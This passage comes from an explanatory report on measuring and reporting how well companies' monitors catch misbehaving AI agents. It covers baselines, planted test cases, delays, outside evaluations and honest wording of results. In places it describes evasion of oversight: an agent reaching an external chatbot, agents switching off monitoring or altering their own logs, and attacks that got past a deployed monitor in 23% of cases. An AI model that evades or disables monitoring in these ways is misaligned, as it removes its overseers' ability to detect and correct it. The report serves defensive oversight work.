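The number of stages varies between companies. OpenAI lists four automated layers, from probes of the model's internal activity to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. If bad transcripts had to pass through all five stages, and each stage passed on 90% of those it received, only 59% would reach the end.

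The report should also give the delay at each stage. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident report about an agent that reached an external chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. A report that gave only the delay before the flag would leave out most of the time in which the agent could have done damage.

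### If prevalence falls or the budget doubles

A short table can show readers how far they can apply the results to other conditions. The next table assumes that the monitor and the rule keep the same recall when bad transcripts become ten times rarer.

| | As tested | Prevalence falls tenfold | Budget doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts found: monitor | 60 | 6 | 60 to 75 |
| Bad transcripts found: simple rule | 20 | 2 | 20 to 40 |
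| Bad transcripts found: human triage | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Bad transcripts found: random audit | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Monitor's precision | 12% | 1.2% | 6% to 7.5% |
| Monitor's lift | 120 | 120 | 60 to 75 |
| Monitor's net weekly value after running costs, if a catch is worth 100 reviews | 5,400 | 0 | 4,900 to 6,400 |

When prevalence falls tenfold, the monitor's lift stays at 120 but its net value disappears, which anyone tracking only the lift would miss. The comparison also becomes much harder to repeat. In a typical week, the monitor would find about five bad transcripts that the rule missed, and the rule would find about one that the monitor missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance 22% of the time. The company would need about ten weeks of data to collect as much evidence as it now gets in one.

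Doubling the budget raises a different problem, because nobody has labeled the next 500 transcripts on either list. The company can calculate the random audit's result with arithmetic and the triage result from the hours available, but it can only estimate limits for the monitor's result. The last 100 transcripts on the monitor's list contained 3 bad ones, so the next 500 should contain no more than 15 if the hit rate does not rise further down. The extra reviews are worthwhile only if those 500 contain more than 5. Labeling a random 100 of them would give a rough estimate of how many bad ones they contain.

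The assumption that recall stays constant also needs to be checked against new data. Suppose prevalence fell because the developers had fixed the blatant misbehavior, leaving only well-hidden cases. The monitor found 12 out of 50 cases like these, so it would now find two or three bad transcripts a week instead of six. A change in the agents, the monitor's model or its prompt could also alter recall, so it calls for a new test.

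### GovAI's recommendations and Apollo's claims

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, concluded in 2026 that outsiders could not assess the overall effectiveness of monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI from what the two companies had published. It made five recommendations, most of which the running example can answer:

| GovAI's recommendation | Part of the efficacy report | Running example |
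|---|---|---|
| Report the fraction of outputs monitored in each type of deployment | Population and coverage | All logged transcripts |
| Report the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Planted cases | 70 of 100 |
| Report the fraction of those that reviewers escalate | Planted cases | 63 of 70, if reviewers escalate every case they recognize |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Delay | Up to an hour for the flag, a median of three days for the review |
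| Make synthetic attacks similar to hypothetical real ones | Planted cases | Uncertain: the monitor selected 80% of planted cases and an estimated 64% of real ones |

None of the five recommendations is to include a baseline. A company could follow them all and report that 63 of 100 planted attacks led to escalation, and readers still would not know whether a keyword rule would have done as well. The recommendations also do not mention the review budget or false alarms, so a monitor could look good even if it raised far more flags than its reviewers could handle.

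Staff of Apollo Research took another approach in November 2026. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, proposed six claims about monitoring for independent evaluators to test. The first three are:

- **Coverage:** the company has monitors in all internal deployment contexts.
- **Capability:** the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, roughly an agent running inside the company outside its developers' control.
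- **Trust:** the monitors are themselves trusted.

The proposal covers whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. It leaves out sandboxes and other ways of limiting the damage.

An efficacy report should present the coverage claim with the population, and the capability claim with the planted cases and estimated misses. The table for the running example has no entry for trust, but a company that relies on a monitor built from its own models should add one. The METR framework that Griffin and colleagues describe includes a similar question, whether agents can break the monitors. An agent that switches off monitoring or alters its own logs removes transcripts from the population without changing the measured recall.

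These three claims do not require a baseline either. They fit the method in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. A baseline would make the capability claim easier to test. "Monitors would detect it" gives no number, so one miss could be read as a refutation or as an exception. An evaluator could test a claim that the monitor finds at least 20 more bad transcripts a week than a tuned rule, with 500 reviews each. The interval of 25 to 55 supports that claim.

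### What a company can reasonably withhold

Some details should stay private. An agent or user who knew the monitor's prompt could learn to evade the monitor. Griffin and colleagues had the prompt of the OpenAI monitor they tested but developed their attacks only against substitute models, and one method still got past the actual monitor in 23% of successful attacks. They did not measure how much the prompt helped, but the result is a good reason not to publish a prompt that is in use. Published planted cases could also end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil them as tests. Real transcripts may contain customers' information or trade secrets.

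These reasons hardly apply to the figures in an efficacy report. Knowing that the monitor found 60 bad transcripts and the rule found 20 does not help anyone evade either. A company could also publish one line for each planted case, giving its scenario number, the kind of misbehavior, which methods caught it and where the pipeline lost it. Outsiders could then redo the paired test and the bootstrap without seeing any transcripts. Coverage is more sensitive, because a list of unmonitored systems would help an attacker, but the company can publish the share and keep the list private.

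When details must stay private, the usual approach is to have outside assessors check them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether monitors cover the important activity and flag harm reliably, and whether staff review and escalate the flags properly. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Banking and nuclear power already have similar inspections.

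Early experience gives this reply some support. In its first assessment of this kind, at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the monitoring. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the early assessments were short and narrow. During an investigation at OpenAI that summer, evaluators could not query the model involved and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

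The terms of later assessments are mixed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable. They also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreement but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

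"Independently assessed" can therefore mean very different things. A company that uses the phrase should say which figures the assessors recalculated from the original records and which they took from the company's staff. Assessors with access to the transcripts could also run a simple rule on them to supply the baseline that GovAI's recommendations leave out.

### Wording that matches the evidence

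The same results can support a careful sentence or a misleading one. For the running example:

| The evidence supports | The evidence does not support |
|---|---|
| "With 500 reviews each in one week, staff found 60 bad transcripts using the monitor and 20 using a tuned rule." | "The monitor catches 60% of misbehavior." |
| "We estimate that recall is 64%, and it is probably at least 28%." | "The monitor misses only one bad transcript in 3,000." |
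| "The monitor selected 80 of our 100 planted cases, and reviewers recognized 63." | "Our oversight system detects 80% of sabotage." |
| "The monitor found about three times as many bad transcripts as the rule (95% interval 2.0 to 4.6)." | "The monitor is 120 times better than the alternative." |

The first sentence on the right is true in the running example, but the company cannot know that. The second wrongly equates unflagged transcripts with bad ones. Staff found one bad transcript in 3,000 that the monitor had not flagged, and nearly all of the others were harmless.

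*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's safeguards team, is a good example of careful wording. It tests a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after responding, and reports that the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate. Shortening this to "catches 78% of misuse" would be wrong, because the true figure could be lower or higher. If the stronger classifier found only half of all misuse, the method could be catching as little as 39%, plus whatever it found alone. It did find some large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

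Reporting a range of miss rates can be more honest than reporting a single rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a summary of work by Griffin and colleagues at the institute, gives the full range, from 0.2% to 23%. Reporting only the 0.2% rate would have been accurate for one of their tests but would have misled almost every reader.

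Griffin and colleagues explain what a company would have to argue before generalizing from its test results. If the miss rates varied widely, it would have to show why the attacks with low rates resemble real misbehavior more closely than the others. If the miss rates fell in a narrow range, it would have to show that stronger or different attacks would not have widened that range. A company that can do neither should report the miss rate as a result for its own planted cases and describe how it made them.
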